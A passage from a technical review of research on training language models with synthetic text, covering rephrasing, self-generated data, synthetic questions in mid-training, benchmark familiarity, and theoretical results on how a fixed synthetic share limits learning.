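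The megadocs study offers several arguments that distillation is not the whole explanation, including a test with students of 1.5 billion parameters. If synthetic text helped only because the student was much weaker than the generator, a stronger student should gain less. For all three methods, the larger students gained more, by at least 0.06 in loss. But distillation alone would also be expected to produce this result, because a larger student can learn more from the generator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens of real text is still far from matching Llama.

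Another argument rests on an earlier experiment by Suhas Kotha and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as both generator and student. They trained it further on 1.3 million tokens of articles and tested it with questions about them. Repeating the articles raised accuracy by up to 3.5 percent, while training on 840 million tokens of the model's own rephrasings raised it by 16.6 percent. No stronger model was involved, so distillation can't explain this. However, the model could already rephrase well, and the set of articles was tiny. Rephrasings from a weaker Llama model with 1 billion parameters helped little and sometimes did harm.

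The most convincing evidence may be the comparison between shuffled and stitched rephrasings, though the researchers do not present it as a test of distillation. Both use the same kind of text from the same generator and differ only in arrangement. Llama's knowledge is equally available in both, so the improvement from 1.48 to 1.64 times has to come from how the student learns from the text. The larger improvement, from 1 to 1.48 times, has no such control.

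### Averaging several models instead

The study also uses ensembles to test the extra-computation explanation. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models that differ only in their random seeds and the order of their training text. As more models trained only on real text are added, the ensemble's loss approaches 3.31, which is lower than the loss of any single student in the table. The single baseline model therefore missed a good deal of what the 200 million real tokens contained. The drawback is that every model in an ensemble has to run each time someone uses it.

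The team trained students on text that an earlier model of the same size, trained on the same pages, had written without a prompt. Individually, these students did better than the baseline, but an ensemble of them approached a loss of 3.32, no better than an ensemble of ordinary students. According to a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, models with different seeds learn different useful patterns, and a student trained on another model's output learns some of that model's patterns as well as its own. Training on the samples would then work like compressing two models into one, which may explain how plain samples can help. The same effect could explain part of the gain from plain sampling in the contrastive-decoding experiment, because that generator also had the same architecture and corpus as its students.

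Rephrasings did more than this. Ensembles of students trained on any of the three kinds of Llama text approached losses at least 0.12 below 3.31. Llama's outside knowledge could have produced that improvement, while training more models on the same real pages could not.

### A generator trained on the same corpus

Yang and colleagues, at Apple and Stanford, avoid most of this problem by training their generator from scratch on the same corpus as the student model. Their method has three steps.

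1. Find pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it.
2. Take a model that has already trained on the corpus, and train it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Give this generator documents from the corpus, have it write a related document for each, and train a new student from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together.

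The generator gets no instructions about how to use a document. Given a forum page that recommends coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and coffee beans in one sample and compared the city's coffee scene with New York's in another. An outside model measures how similar two documents are so that the program can find the pairs, but it doesn't write any text. According to an earlier version of the paper by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the program also discards pairs that share a run of 13 tokens, which keeps the generator from learning to copy.

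The baseline makes 20 passes over the real text. In the smallest experiment, the synthetic-text student instead makes 12.5 passes over 10 billion real tokens and one pass over 75 billion synthetic tokens, for the same total of 200 billion. A third student trains on fresh text, but in the trillion-token experiments, which produced the 12.5 and 25 percent shares mentioned earlier, the team had only 482 billion tokens of it, so the student made about two passes. Accuracy in the table is averaged over six question-answering tests, and perplexity is measured on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages.

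| Student and budget | Accuracy with repetition | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from fresh text | Share of accuracy gain recovered | Share of perplexity gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.66 | 2.32 | 5.54 | 42% | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 48% | 17% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29 | 1.32 | 2.26 | 58% | 29% |

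The paper emphasises accuracy, where the share of fresh text's gain that synthetic text recovers grows with scale. For perplexity, that share is much smaller in the two large experiments than in the small one. With 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, synthetic text lowered perplexity by 0.02, from 4.51, while fresh text lowered it by 0.12. For accuracy, the recovered share rises from 48 to 58 percent, but much of that rise depends on WebQS, a test of factual questions that provides nearly half of the larger student's total gain. Without WebQS, the shares are 45 and 49 percent.

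The synthetic documents were not better than the real ones. An automatic check found factual errors in 15.1 percent of them in the smallest experiment, 8.7 percent in the next and 6.5 percent in the largest, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents. In the smallest experiment, a quarter of the synthetic documents had little to do with the document they started from. The student trained on synthetic documents did worse than the baseline at first and overtook it only when repeating the real text had stopped helping. If the synthetic text were of higher quality, it should have helped from the beginning.

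Yang and colleagues believe the gain comes from relations between documents. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict each document separately. To write a related document $d_2$ from $d_1$, the generator has to work out which concept $c$ they share:

$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)\,dc.$$

The formula assumes that two documents about the same concept are otherwise independent. A student trained on the generator's text then learns some of the connections between documents indirectly. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it, because it has no control in which the same model writes text without training on pairs of documents. If that text helped the student just as much, the connections would not matter.

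Extra computation might also explain the gain. The budgets match only for the students' own training, and the generator starts from the finished baseline model, which took a whole pretraining run, so averaging the predictions of two baseline models would have been a fairer comparison. Every student also used the same training settings, so the baseline did not get the tuning for repeated text that the Stanford team found important. Still, this is the largest experiment in which the generator learned almost everything from the student's corpus, and the gain appeared in all three runs.

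### Updating the generator when the student stops improving

A fixed generator keeps producing text about things the student model has already learned. Yu and Xiong, at Carnegie Mellon University, built SynPro, which updates the generator during training. The student starts with real text and one set of rewritten documents. When its loss on the reference set stops improving, SynPro updates the generator through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The new generator rewrites the whole corpus again, and the student continues training on all the text so far. The cycle ended after three rounds.

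Some rewritten documents keep the original form, and others turn it into questions, analyses or explanations. The score for each has three parts: how well it reads, how faithful it is to the source, and how useful it is to the student. The last part is

$$r(\tilde{x}) = L(\tilde{x} \mid M) - L(\tilde{x} \mid M'),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the new text, $M$ is the stalled student and $M'$ is a copy of it after training on the reference set. If learning the reference set makes a text easier to predict, the two probably have something in common, so training on the text should help with the reference set as well. This shortcut saves having to train a separate copy of the student on every candidate text.

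Yu and Xiong trained students with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, each on a tenth of the text usually considered optimal for its size. Matching SynPro's results would take 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as matching those of repetition, and 8.6 times as much in a further run with a slightly larger corpus. These multiples make the gains sound larger than they are, because small models improve very slowly with more text. For the 400-million-parameter student, a factor of 5.2 corresponds to a rise in average accuracy from 46.8 to 50.3 percent. That student also trained for more than four times as many tokens with SynPro as with repetition, although repetition had already stopped helping.

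The two larger students even did better than students trained on the same number of tokens of fresh text. The 2-billion-parameter student's results on individual tests suggest why.

| Test | Repetition | SynPro | Fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 39.80 | 47.26 | 41.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | 37.46 | 44.15 | 40.80 |
| HellaSwag | 52.08 | 53.91 | 56.48 |
| PIQA | 70.13 | 71.11 | 73.45 |
| WinoGrande | 54.30 | 56.99 | 59.12 |
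| Average of nine tests | 54.47 | 58.59 | 57.78 |

SynPro beat fresh text by 3 to 6 points on two tests of direct questions, and lost by 2 to 3 points on tests where the model continues a scene, picks a method or fills in a word. Practice at answering questions is a likelier cause of the wins than greater knowledge of science, because 4 billion tokens are unlikely to contain more school science than 70 billion tokens from the same source. Many of the rewritten documents are questions with answers, and the usefulness score favours text of that kind because the reference set, FLAN, is a collection of language tasks written as instructions. HellaSwag, where SynPro recovered about 40 percent of the gain from fresh text, is probably a better guide to how much more the student learned from its corpus.

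SynPro's generator starts from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an outside model, so distillation is possible here too. The evidence suggests that the gains did not come from outside facts. The reward for faithfulness raised the share of faithful questions and answers from 34.8 percent for the original model to 96.1 percent. Without that reward, the 400-million-parameter student recovered only 39 percent of the gain from fresh text, compared with 79 percent for the full system. Without the reward for usefulness, it recovered 52 percent, so aiming the text at what the student has yet to learn also seems to matter. The generator did, however, bring skill at writing questions from its earlier training.

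### Text a model writes without a prompt

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, tested whether a model already trained on its real corpus can still improve by training on its own text. They had a finished base model generate about 5 million tokens without a prompt, then trained the same model on them for 40 passes at a very low learning rate. This setup removed nearly everything that could carry information into the synthetic text.

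Training on synthetic text raised the small Qwen2.5-0.5B's scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and they stayed higher. With text sampled at a high temperature, its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, jumped early and then fell back towards its starting point. Gains on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, were modest. When the same model was trained on the same amount of real text from Common Corpus, a public multilingual collection, its mathematics scores stayed flat or fell and its programming score declined steadily, so the low learning rate and additional training can't fully explain the gains from synthetic text. LLaMA-3.2-1B benefited less from synthetic text. It gained only on multiple-choice tests of comprehension and knowledge, where real text often helped as much, and it got worse at programming.

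Qwen2.5-0.5B improved most with its own text, less with text from Qwen2.5-7B, still less with text from the newer and stronger Qwen3-8B, and least with text from LLaMA, although distillation would predict that text from a stronger model helps more. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a model's own text brings out abilities it already has but seldom uses, and that a text's usefulness depends on which model is trained on it. They did not measure how the different texts change the model's parameters, so the mechanism is a hypothesis. At least on GSM8K, the improvement does not seem to come from accidental practice on test-like questions, because samples that had little in common with the test questions helped as much as more similar ones.

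The team also found that models forget exact wording when they train on their own text. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data, could at first complete about 540 of 30,000 passages of ordinary text word for word. After training on its own samples, it could complete about 34, while its ARC-Challenge score rose by about 2.5 points. This fits the idea that synthetic text counteracts memorising. But Pythia-1B, trained at the same learning rate, lost its early test gains while continuing to lose memorised passages, so forgetting exact wording doesn't by itself make a model better.

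Common Corpus is an imperfect control because it is not the text that Qwen trained on. Its documents may match mathematics and programming less well than the text Qwen generates on its own. A stricter test would compare Pythia's own samples with an equal amount of the text it trained on. If the samples still did better, neither new information nor a better choice of subjects would be likely to explain the difference.

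## Adding synthetic questions and reasoning to the training of larger models

Even when real text is plentiful, developers of larger models add synthetic questions, worked solutions and rationales, mainly to improve reasoning. They often save much of this synthetic text for the last part of pretraining.

### Why developers add worked solutions, and why late

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues explain in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that a person's solution to a mathematics problem may begin with the final answer, even though the writer found it last. A model trained on that solution has to predict the answer before it has read any of the steps. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so its solutions are easier to learn from. Abdin and colleagues also argue that if a fact occurs only in web forums, a model will give it a low probability in a conversation with a user. Rewriting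 the fact in the style of an assistant's answer makes it more accessible in such conversations.

*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, states that natural text is not dense or long enough to train complex reasoning. The model's developers collected over 250 million mathematical problems and had open models write the solutions.

Many developers concentrate synthetic questions and reasoning in mid-training, a phase between the main part of pretraining and the fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but on a different mixture and usually with a falling learning rate. Suppose a developer has 50 billion tokens of synthetic questions and a total budget of 20 trillion. If the developer spreads the questions evenly, they make up 0.25 percent of the text at every stage, but if the developer saves them for the last 100 billion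 tokens, they make up half of the text in that stage. The synthetic share of the whole run is the same in both cases, so it is of little use for predicting how strongly the questions affect the finished model.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training phase of 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80 percent of them synthetic. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA switched from a diverse data mixture to a higher-quality one after 15 of 20 trillion tokens, and began lowering the learning rate at the same point. *It's All Training* replaces all these phases with a single one, using a corpus called SYNTH. Developers disagree most about text written as instructions and answers. A survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), found reports of both benefits and limitations from training on such text.

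Late phases also take little compute to study, because a team can train copies of a partly trained model on different mixtures without repeating the trillions of tokens that came before.

### NVIDIA's test of synthetic questions

NVIDIA generated new questions from the training portions of many public datasets, covering science, general facts, logic, mathematics, code and reading. It used the existing questions as patterns for the task, difficulty and answer format. Some new questions are multiple choice and others have free-form answers, and many answers include background knowledge or reasoning. NVIDIA then trained a Nemotron base model for another 100 billion tokens.

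| Test | Without the questions | With the questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 30.8 | 41.9 | 11.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 66.6 | 1.8 |
| Code (average) | 73.2 | 75.1 | 1.9 |
| Commonsense | 72.9 | 74.5 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics (average) | 87.6 | 87.9 | 0.3 |

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* calls this an ablation, so the first column presumably comes from a run of equal length without the questions. The report doesn't describe that run or give the questions' share of the 100 billion tokens.

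The only large gain is 11.1 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options. The average gain on the other four measures is 1.4 points. The smallest version of GPQA has only 198 questions, and on that version a gain of 11.1 points would be about 2.3 standard errors. That is probably more than luck, but the true size of the gain is uncertain.

The starting GPQA score of 30.8 is also odd. It is barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, yet the same model scored 64.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The model probably knows more science than its starting GPQA score suggests, and the synthetic questions may have taught it to apply that knowledge to GPQA-style questions.

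### Learning the subject or learning the task

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls it "task contamination" when pretraining data contains a benchmark's training examples. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may need to reason to solve a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. NVIDIA did not use the test portions and wrote new questions, so its gains are unlikely to come from memorised answers, but the new questions deliberately keep the structure and format of the old ones.

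In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, or on reworded versions of that half, and tested it on the other half. This resembles training on questions modelled on a dataset's training portion and then taking its test. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy on the unseen half rose by about 20 points with either kind of text. The gain was still 10 to 11 points when only 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded test questions. Texts that were only close in meaning to the MuSR questions barely helped, so the model seems to have learned the task more than the subject. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed about the same, but that test is a weak control because Olmo scored near chance on it.

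The same question applies even more strongly to NVIDIA's legal data. Adding the data to training for 100 billion tokens raised a smaller Nemotron model's average on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. Several of the synthetic datasets follow LegalBench tasks closely, and one has the benchmark's name in its title. The gain may be enough for a developer who wants a model for exactly those tasks, but it is poor evidence of better legal reasoning in general.

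One way to separate ability from familiarity is to train every model on the task before testing it. Wang and Heckel (2026) do this with reinforcement learning in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They first train the model on a single solved question, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this extra training, fine-tuned versions of the mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points above their base model, but afterwards the gap nearly vanished. Versions trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so familiarity can't explain every gain from synthetic reasoning. If NVIDIA gave its two models the same extra training and most of the GPQA gap remained, knowledge or reasoning would be the more likely cause.

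*MiST* (2026), a study of cybersecurity models, excluded the multiple-choice format entirely from its synthetic text because most of its tests use that format. It also removed training samples that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied such a filter to training samples that were equivalent to test questions, it removed only 6 percent of them for one programming benchmark and 0.1 percent for another.

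### A comparison that found almost no difference

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe Steerling-8B, a model that learns by filling in masked tokens. They pretrained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, then trained three copies for another 10 billion tokens each. One copy trained on real web pages, another on questions and answers generated from web pages, and the third on both.

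| Test (percent correct) | Before this phase | Real web text | Synthetic web text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | 14.0 | 44.1 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 48.4 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 49.9 |
| HellaSwag | 67.3 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| HumanEval | 4.9 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| WinoGrande | 59.6 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 61.8 |
| Average | 37.3 | 44.0 | 44.1 | 43.9 |

The three averages differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Madsen and colleagues chose real pages for the rest of mid-training because the copy of the model trained with them did best on MMLU and GSM8K. But its lead on GSM8K over the copy trained with synthetic data is about 20 questions out of 1,319, less than one standard error.

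All three copies also trained on the same mathematical text. It probably made up half of each mixture, because the real-text copy's scores match those of another run in the paper that used 5 billion tokens of web pages and 5 billion from a collection called Dolmino Math. That collection consists mostly of model-written problems and solutions. The GSM8K score tripled in every copy, which accounts for three quarters of the rise in the average. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of web text in a mixture that already had many synthetic worked solutions.

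The model had also already been trained on this kind of synthetic web text. Its pretraining corpus contained 498 billion tokens of such questions and answers, about a hundred times the 5 billion it now received, so the addition was unlikely to make much difference.

NVIDIA's experiment was ten times as long as the Steerling team's, but the content of the questions is probably the more important difference. NVIDIA modelled its questions on test-like datasets and compared training with and without them. The Steerling team used questions about the contents of web pages and compared them with the pages themselves. The two results are compatible because questions that closely resemble a test can raise scores on that test a great deal, even if replacing a little more web text with rephrased web text changes almost nothing.

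### Rationales chosen by perplexity

The methods described so far add whole documents, whereas *REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) inserts rationales into existing documents and uses perplexity to decide which rationales to keep. As described earlier, inserted rationales also gave the largest gain when real text was scarce. The REER-PT procedure has five steps.

1. A scoring model measures the perplexity of every sentence in a document, and the program ranks the sentences from the hardest to the easiest to predict.
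2. An annotation model skips hard sentences that nobody could infer from the text before them, such as those that introduce an arbitrary name or date. The program selects at most one position per 1,000 tokens.
3. For each position, the annotation model writes several notes, typically of 500 to 1,000 words, that explain how the earlier text leads to the later text. The program discards notes that give away what comes next.
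4. The annotation model rewrites each note piece by piece, and the program keeps whichever version gives the following passage the lowest perplexity.
5. If the best note lowers that perplexity compared with having no note, the program inserts it before the passage. The original text stays unchanged.

This turned 23 billion tokens of source text into 42 billion. The scoring model's perplexity fell on every measure.

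| Tokens measured | No notes | First drafts of the notes | Refined notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text, including the notes | 18.69 | 11.89 | 11.40 |
| Original text only | 18.69 | 18.08 | 17.66 |
| Passages that follow a note | 24.78 | 21.93 | 20.55 |

The drop of 7.29 in the first row is the least informative because the notes are easier to predict than the documents. If the measured text contains notes and documents in the same proportions as the whole corpus, the notes alone have a perplexity of about 6.7. On the original text, perplexity fell by 1.03, or 5.5 percent. The first drafts already gave about two thirds of the reduction on passages that follow a note.

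### Is this better prediction of plain text?

These figures describe how well a fixed model predicts a passage after reading a note about it. The annotation model had seen the passage when it wrote the note, and the program kept the notes that made that particular passage likely. A reader of plain text has no such help. For a context $c$ and a continuation $y$, a model that thought of a note $a$ before predicting would give the continuation the probability

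$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\, p(y \mid c, a).$$

REER-PT selects notes that raise $p(y \mid c, a)$. Plain prediction also depends on $p(a \mid c)$, the probability of generating the useful note without seeing the text that follows.

Suppose a page describes a bridge carrying three times its planned traffic, then mentions a ban on lorries. A model gives "lorries" a probability of 0.5 after a note about weight limits on overloaded bridges, and 0.05 after any other note. If the model would generate the weight-limit note one time in ten, its probability for "lorries" in plain text is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. The perplexity of that word is 2 with the note and 10.5 without it. Training on such notes improves prediction of plain text only if the model being trained becomes more likely to connect overloaded bridges with weight limits when no note is supplied.

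Measuring the students on held-out documents without notes would settle this. Que and colleagues report only the students' training loss, which was generally lower late in training for the student with annotated text. This is weak evidence because that student's text includes 19 billion tokens of notes that are easy to predict. If the rest of its text has a perplexity of about 18, the notes alone would lower its average loss by about 0.03.

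The two students, with 680 million parameters each, also trained on the same 500 billion tokens of general text. The student trained with notes scored higher on all 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 1.1 points on average. The largest gains were 2.07 points each on GPQA and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but both students were close to chance on GPQA, where the gain is about four questions. The student trained with notes scored 1.8 to 2.7 points lower on all three programming tests. Que and colleagues suspect that notes in the middle of program code taught it to mix explanations into its programs.

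Each model was trained only once, so a lucky seed could have raised scores on several tests at once. The student trained with annotations also received 542 billion tokens, compared with 523 billion for the other, and its extra tokens came from another model, so distillation may have helped. A useful control would insert notes of the same length that the same annotation model wrote without access to the continuation. If those notes helped as much, choosing notes by perplexity would be unnecessary.

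### Reasoning text early or late

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether a model trained on reasoning text only in fine-tuning can catch up with models that also had it in pretraining. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. For three of them, 20 percent of the text was questions with reasoned answers. One model's questions came from a large, varied collection, another's from a small collection with long solutions from strong models, and the third's from both. They then fine-tuned all four models on the small collection. The two score columns use different sets of tests.

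| Reasoning text in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning | | 34.0 |
| Small collection | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling the fine-tuning did not close the gap. Adding the small collection to the large one made no difference straight after pretraining but raised the score by 4 points after fine-tuning, so testing only after pretraining can miss part of a mixture's effect.

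The early gains with the large collection, which is more than half mathematics, were mostly in mathematics. The mathematics average rose from 47.2 to 75.6, while an average of science, commonsense and reading tests rose only from 75.6 to 76.5.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the three models saw more reasoning text overall. They had 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining and then the same fine-tuning as the baseline. After pretraining, the baseline averaged 47.1 on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it scored only 41.1 on MMLU, while the model that had trained on both collections scored 72.9. The baseline is unlikely to have forgotten that much, so some of the final gap may come from its trouble producing long reasoned answers.

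Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, varied when data was added during pretraining, using much smaller models and 128 billion tokens of text. Their main case is program code, mostly written by people. When code was added after 12 billion tokens, making it 80 percent of the mix gave the lowest loss on code after fine-tuning. When it was added after 105 billion, 80 percent did substantially worse than 10 percent. Raising the share therefore can't make up for starting late.

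Worked mathematics problems gave a similar result. For a model with 160 million parameters, making them 12 percent of the training text from about 42 billion tokens onwards gave a loss of 1.114 on GSM8K after fine-tuning. Switching entirely to mathematics for the last 23 billion tokens gave 1.159, hardly better than the 1.163 with no mathematics. The better run used less than half as much mathematical text. It also had a lower loss on ordinary web pages (5.230 compared with 5.326), so keeping web text in the mixture protected the model's prediction of general text.

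Liu and colleagues also tried general instructions and questions about everyday knowledge, which had almost no effect, even on a test of science questions. They fine-tuned every model on the target task before measuring its loss, which would remove any advantage from already knowing the format. This result fits the suspicion that part of NVIDIA's gain comes from familiarity with the format, although the models here had at most a billion parameters.

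The evidence favours adding some reasoning text well before the end of training and continuing to train on real text alongside it. Neither study directly tests the timing by giving large models the same synthetic reasoning tokens early, late or throughout training, with identical fine-tuning afterwards.

### The price in factual recall

Before choosing the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on synthetic text with no web pages, making more than 20 passes over each source. The table shows how these models' scores differ from those of the earlier phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. MATH consists of competition problems, and TriviaQA of factual questions.

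| Training text | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text only | +0.8 | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic text, half rewritten web pages | +0.3 | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

The synthetic-only models also invented more facts. Rewritten web pages halved the loss on TriviaQA, probably because the original pages supplied the rarer facts. The new models also used newer synthetic sources than phi-3-medium, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

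Microsoft found the same tradeoff between math and factual recall when it compared mixtures using models with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Compared with the model trained on the mixture Microsoft finally chose, one trained mostly on synthetic text scored 4.0 points higher on MATH and 3.0 lower on TriviaQA. A model trained on synthetic text and filtered web pages scored 0.7 lower on MATH and 6.9 higher on TriviaQA. The mostly synthetic mixture had the best average over eight tests, by 0.8 points, but only one of those tests measured factual recall. Microsoft accepted a slightly lower average in exchange for better factual recall. Its final mixture was 40 percent synthetic text, 15 percent rewritten pages, 15 percent web pages, 20 percent code and 10 percent books, papers and similar sources.

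Synthetic questions can also target facts directly. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used a generator to extract statements from Wikipedia articles and turn them into questions. Adding these during the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 40.2 to 50.2. NVIDIA had converted the test to multiple choice, and some of the training questions were also multiple choice, so part of the gain may again come from familiarity with the format. Asking the same questions without answer options would show how many more facts the model could recall unaided.

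## Why a fixed share of synthetic text can hold a model back

Microsoft reduced Phi-4's losses in factual recall by changing its training mixture, but some theoretical work suggests that such losses can be harder to remove. If a fixed share of the training data comes from a slightly inaccurate generator, part of the generator's error remains in the student model, however much data the student trains on.

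### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proved that a fixed share of synthetic data can hold back a regression model, which learns to predict a number from other numbers. The error of such a model normally keeps falling towards the lowest possible value as the training set grows, but with a fixed synthetic share it levels off above that value. According to the published abstract, one synthetic example per thousand is enough to cause this effect. The figure in the 2024 preprint is 1 percent.

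"Collapse" here means only that more data stops helping. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more literally, for models that deteriorate over repeated rounds of training until they are useless. In the regression result, the remaining error is $p^2c^2$, where $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the generator's rule and the true one. At a share of 1 percent, the remaining error is a ten-thousandth of what it would be for a student trained only on synthetic data. A floor this low matters only for a student that would otherwise learn the true rule almost exactly.

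Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers their effective share, but the floor disappears only if that share shrinks towards zero as the data grows.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on BabiStories, a set of children's stories, and report that the results agree with the theory. But the stories treated as real in this experiment were written by Mixtral, an open language model. The experiment therefore compares one model's stories with another's, and provides little evidence about what happens when synthetic text replaces human writing, which is much more varied.

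The theory also predicts that larger models amplify the effect up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Beyond that threshold, larger models may reduce the effect but can't eliminate it. The threshold rises with the amount of data, so a language model trained on trillions of tokens is probably well below it. In the GPT-2 test of model size, deeper models had lower loss than shallower ones up to about 30 billion tokens and higher loss after that, as the theory predicts. However, these models trained only on synthetic stories, so the test doesn't show how model size changes the effect of a mixture.

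### A worked case

The cause of the floor is easier to see in a simpler setting, linear regression. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), Li and Zou analyse a student model that updates its parameters after each example, as language models do after each batch. Real and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but the synthetic answers come from a slightly inaccurate teacher model.

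Suppose the true relation is $y = 1.0x$ plus noise, and the teacher believes it is $y = 0.8x$. The student has a single parameter, its slope $w$. If $x^2$ averages 1, the student's average squared error on the mixture, apart from noise, is

$$(1-p)(w-1.0)^2 + p\,(w-0.8)^2.$$

This is smallest at $w = 1.0 - 0.2p$, so the student's slope lies between the two slopes. In general, if the teacher's slope is off by $\delta$, the student's is off by $p\delta$. Li and Zou define the error as half the squared difference, so the excess error on real data is $\tfrac{1}{2}p^2\delta^2$.

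With a limited number of examples, the student also has an error from noise. If the noise has variance 1 and $x$ is always 1 or −1, this error is about $1/(2T)$ after $T$ examples. The last column of the table gives the number of examples at which this error equals the floor.

| Synthetic share | Slope the student settles on | Error floor | Examples until the noise error equals the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
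| 1% | 0.998 | 0.000002 | 250,000 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 2,500 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.0018 | 280 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.0162 | 31 |

The floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so it is nine times as high at 90 percent synthetic text as at 30 percent. At 1 percent, the floor still exists, but an experiment with 10,000 examples would not detect it.

Li and Zou prove that the same thing happens with many parameters. Their bound separates two effects of the teacher's error. Switching at random between real and synthetic examples acts like extra noise, which fades as training continues. The error also pulls the student steadily towards the teacher's rule, which produces a floor of order $p^2\delta^2$ that further training doesn't remove. Averaging the student's parameters over the whole run doesn't remove it either.

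Here, the number $D$ of features the student can use represents model size. The floor is proportional to $p^2(1 - D^{1-b})$, where a larger $b$ means that more of the teacher's error lies in the most common patterns. If $b$ is 2, going from 10 to 100 features raises the floor from 90 to 99 percent of its limit. A larger student can copy the teacher's mistakes more fully, but the floor cannot rise above this limit. It also fits the real data better, so its total error may still be lower.

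### Synthetic text first, real text after

The floor on excess error comes from mixing synthetic and real data throughout training. Li and Zou show that it disappears if the student trains on all the synthetic data first and then only on real data. The synthetic stage then affects only where the student starts the real stage, and each real example moves the student further from the teacher's mistakes. With enough real data, the excess error falls to zero, whatever the synthetic share.

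For this order to beat real data alone, the synthetic stage has to leave the student closer to the truth than it was at the start. In the case with one slope, the exact condition is

$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} < (w_0 - \theta)^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the true slope, $w_0$ the student's initial slope, $M$ the number of synthetic examples and $\sigma^2$ the variance of their noise. A student that starts at 0 is off by 1.0, so a teacher that is off by 0.2 is useful after only two synthetic examples if the noise variance is 1. A student that starts at 0.9 is already closer than the teacher, and no amount of synthetic data will help it.

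The advantage shrinks as the real stage goes on. If that stage removes nine tenths of the initial error in the slope, a student that starts at the teacher's slope ends up off by 0.02, and one that starts at 0 ends up off by 0.1. Their excess errors, ignoring noise, are 0.0002 and 0.005. With many more real examples, both would be negligible.

When the student has many parameters, real examples quickly correct its mistakes about common patterns, because those patterns appear often, but correct its mistakes about rare patterns slowly. Synthetic data therefore helps most when the teacher is reliable about rare patterns, but language models tend to be least reliable about rare facts and unusual wording.

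The comparison also assumes that both students train on the same real data, with the synthetic data added to it. It therefore doesn't show that a developer should cut real text to make room for a synthetic stage.

Developers who save synthetic questions for the end of pretraining do the opposite of what Li and Zou recommend. In the worked case, a student that trained on real data first and synthetic data last would end up near the teacher's slope of 0.8. But Li and Zou measure how well the student predicts real data, while developers add synthetic questions late to improve reasoning and the ability to answer in a useful format. A late synthetic phase could improve both and still make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

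### The tests on WikiText-103

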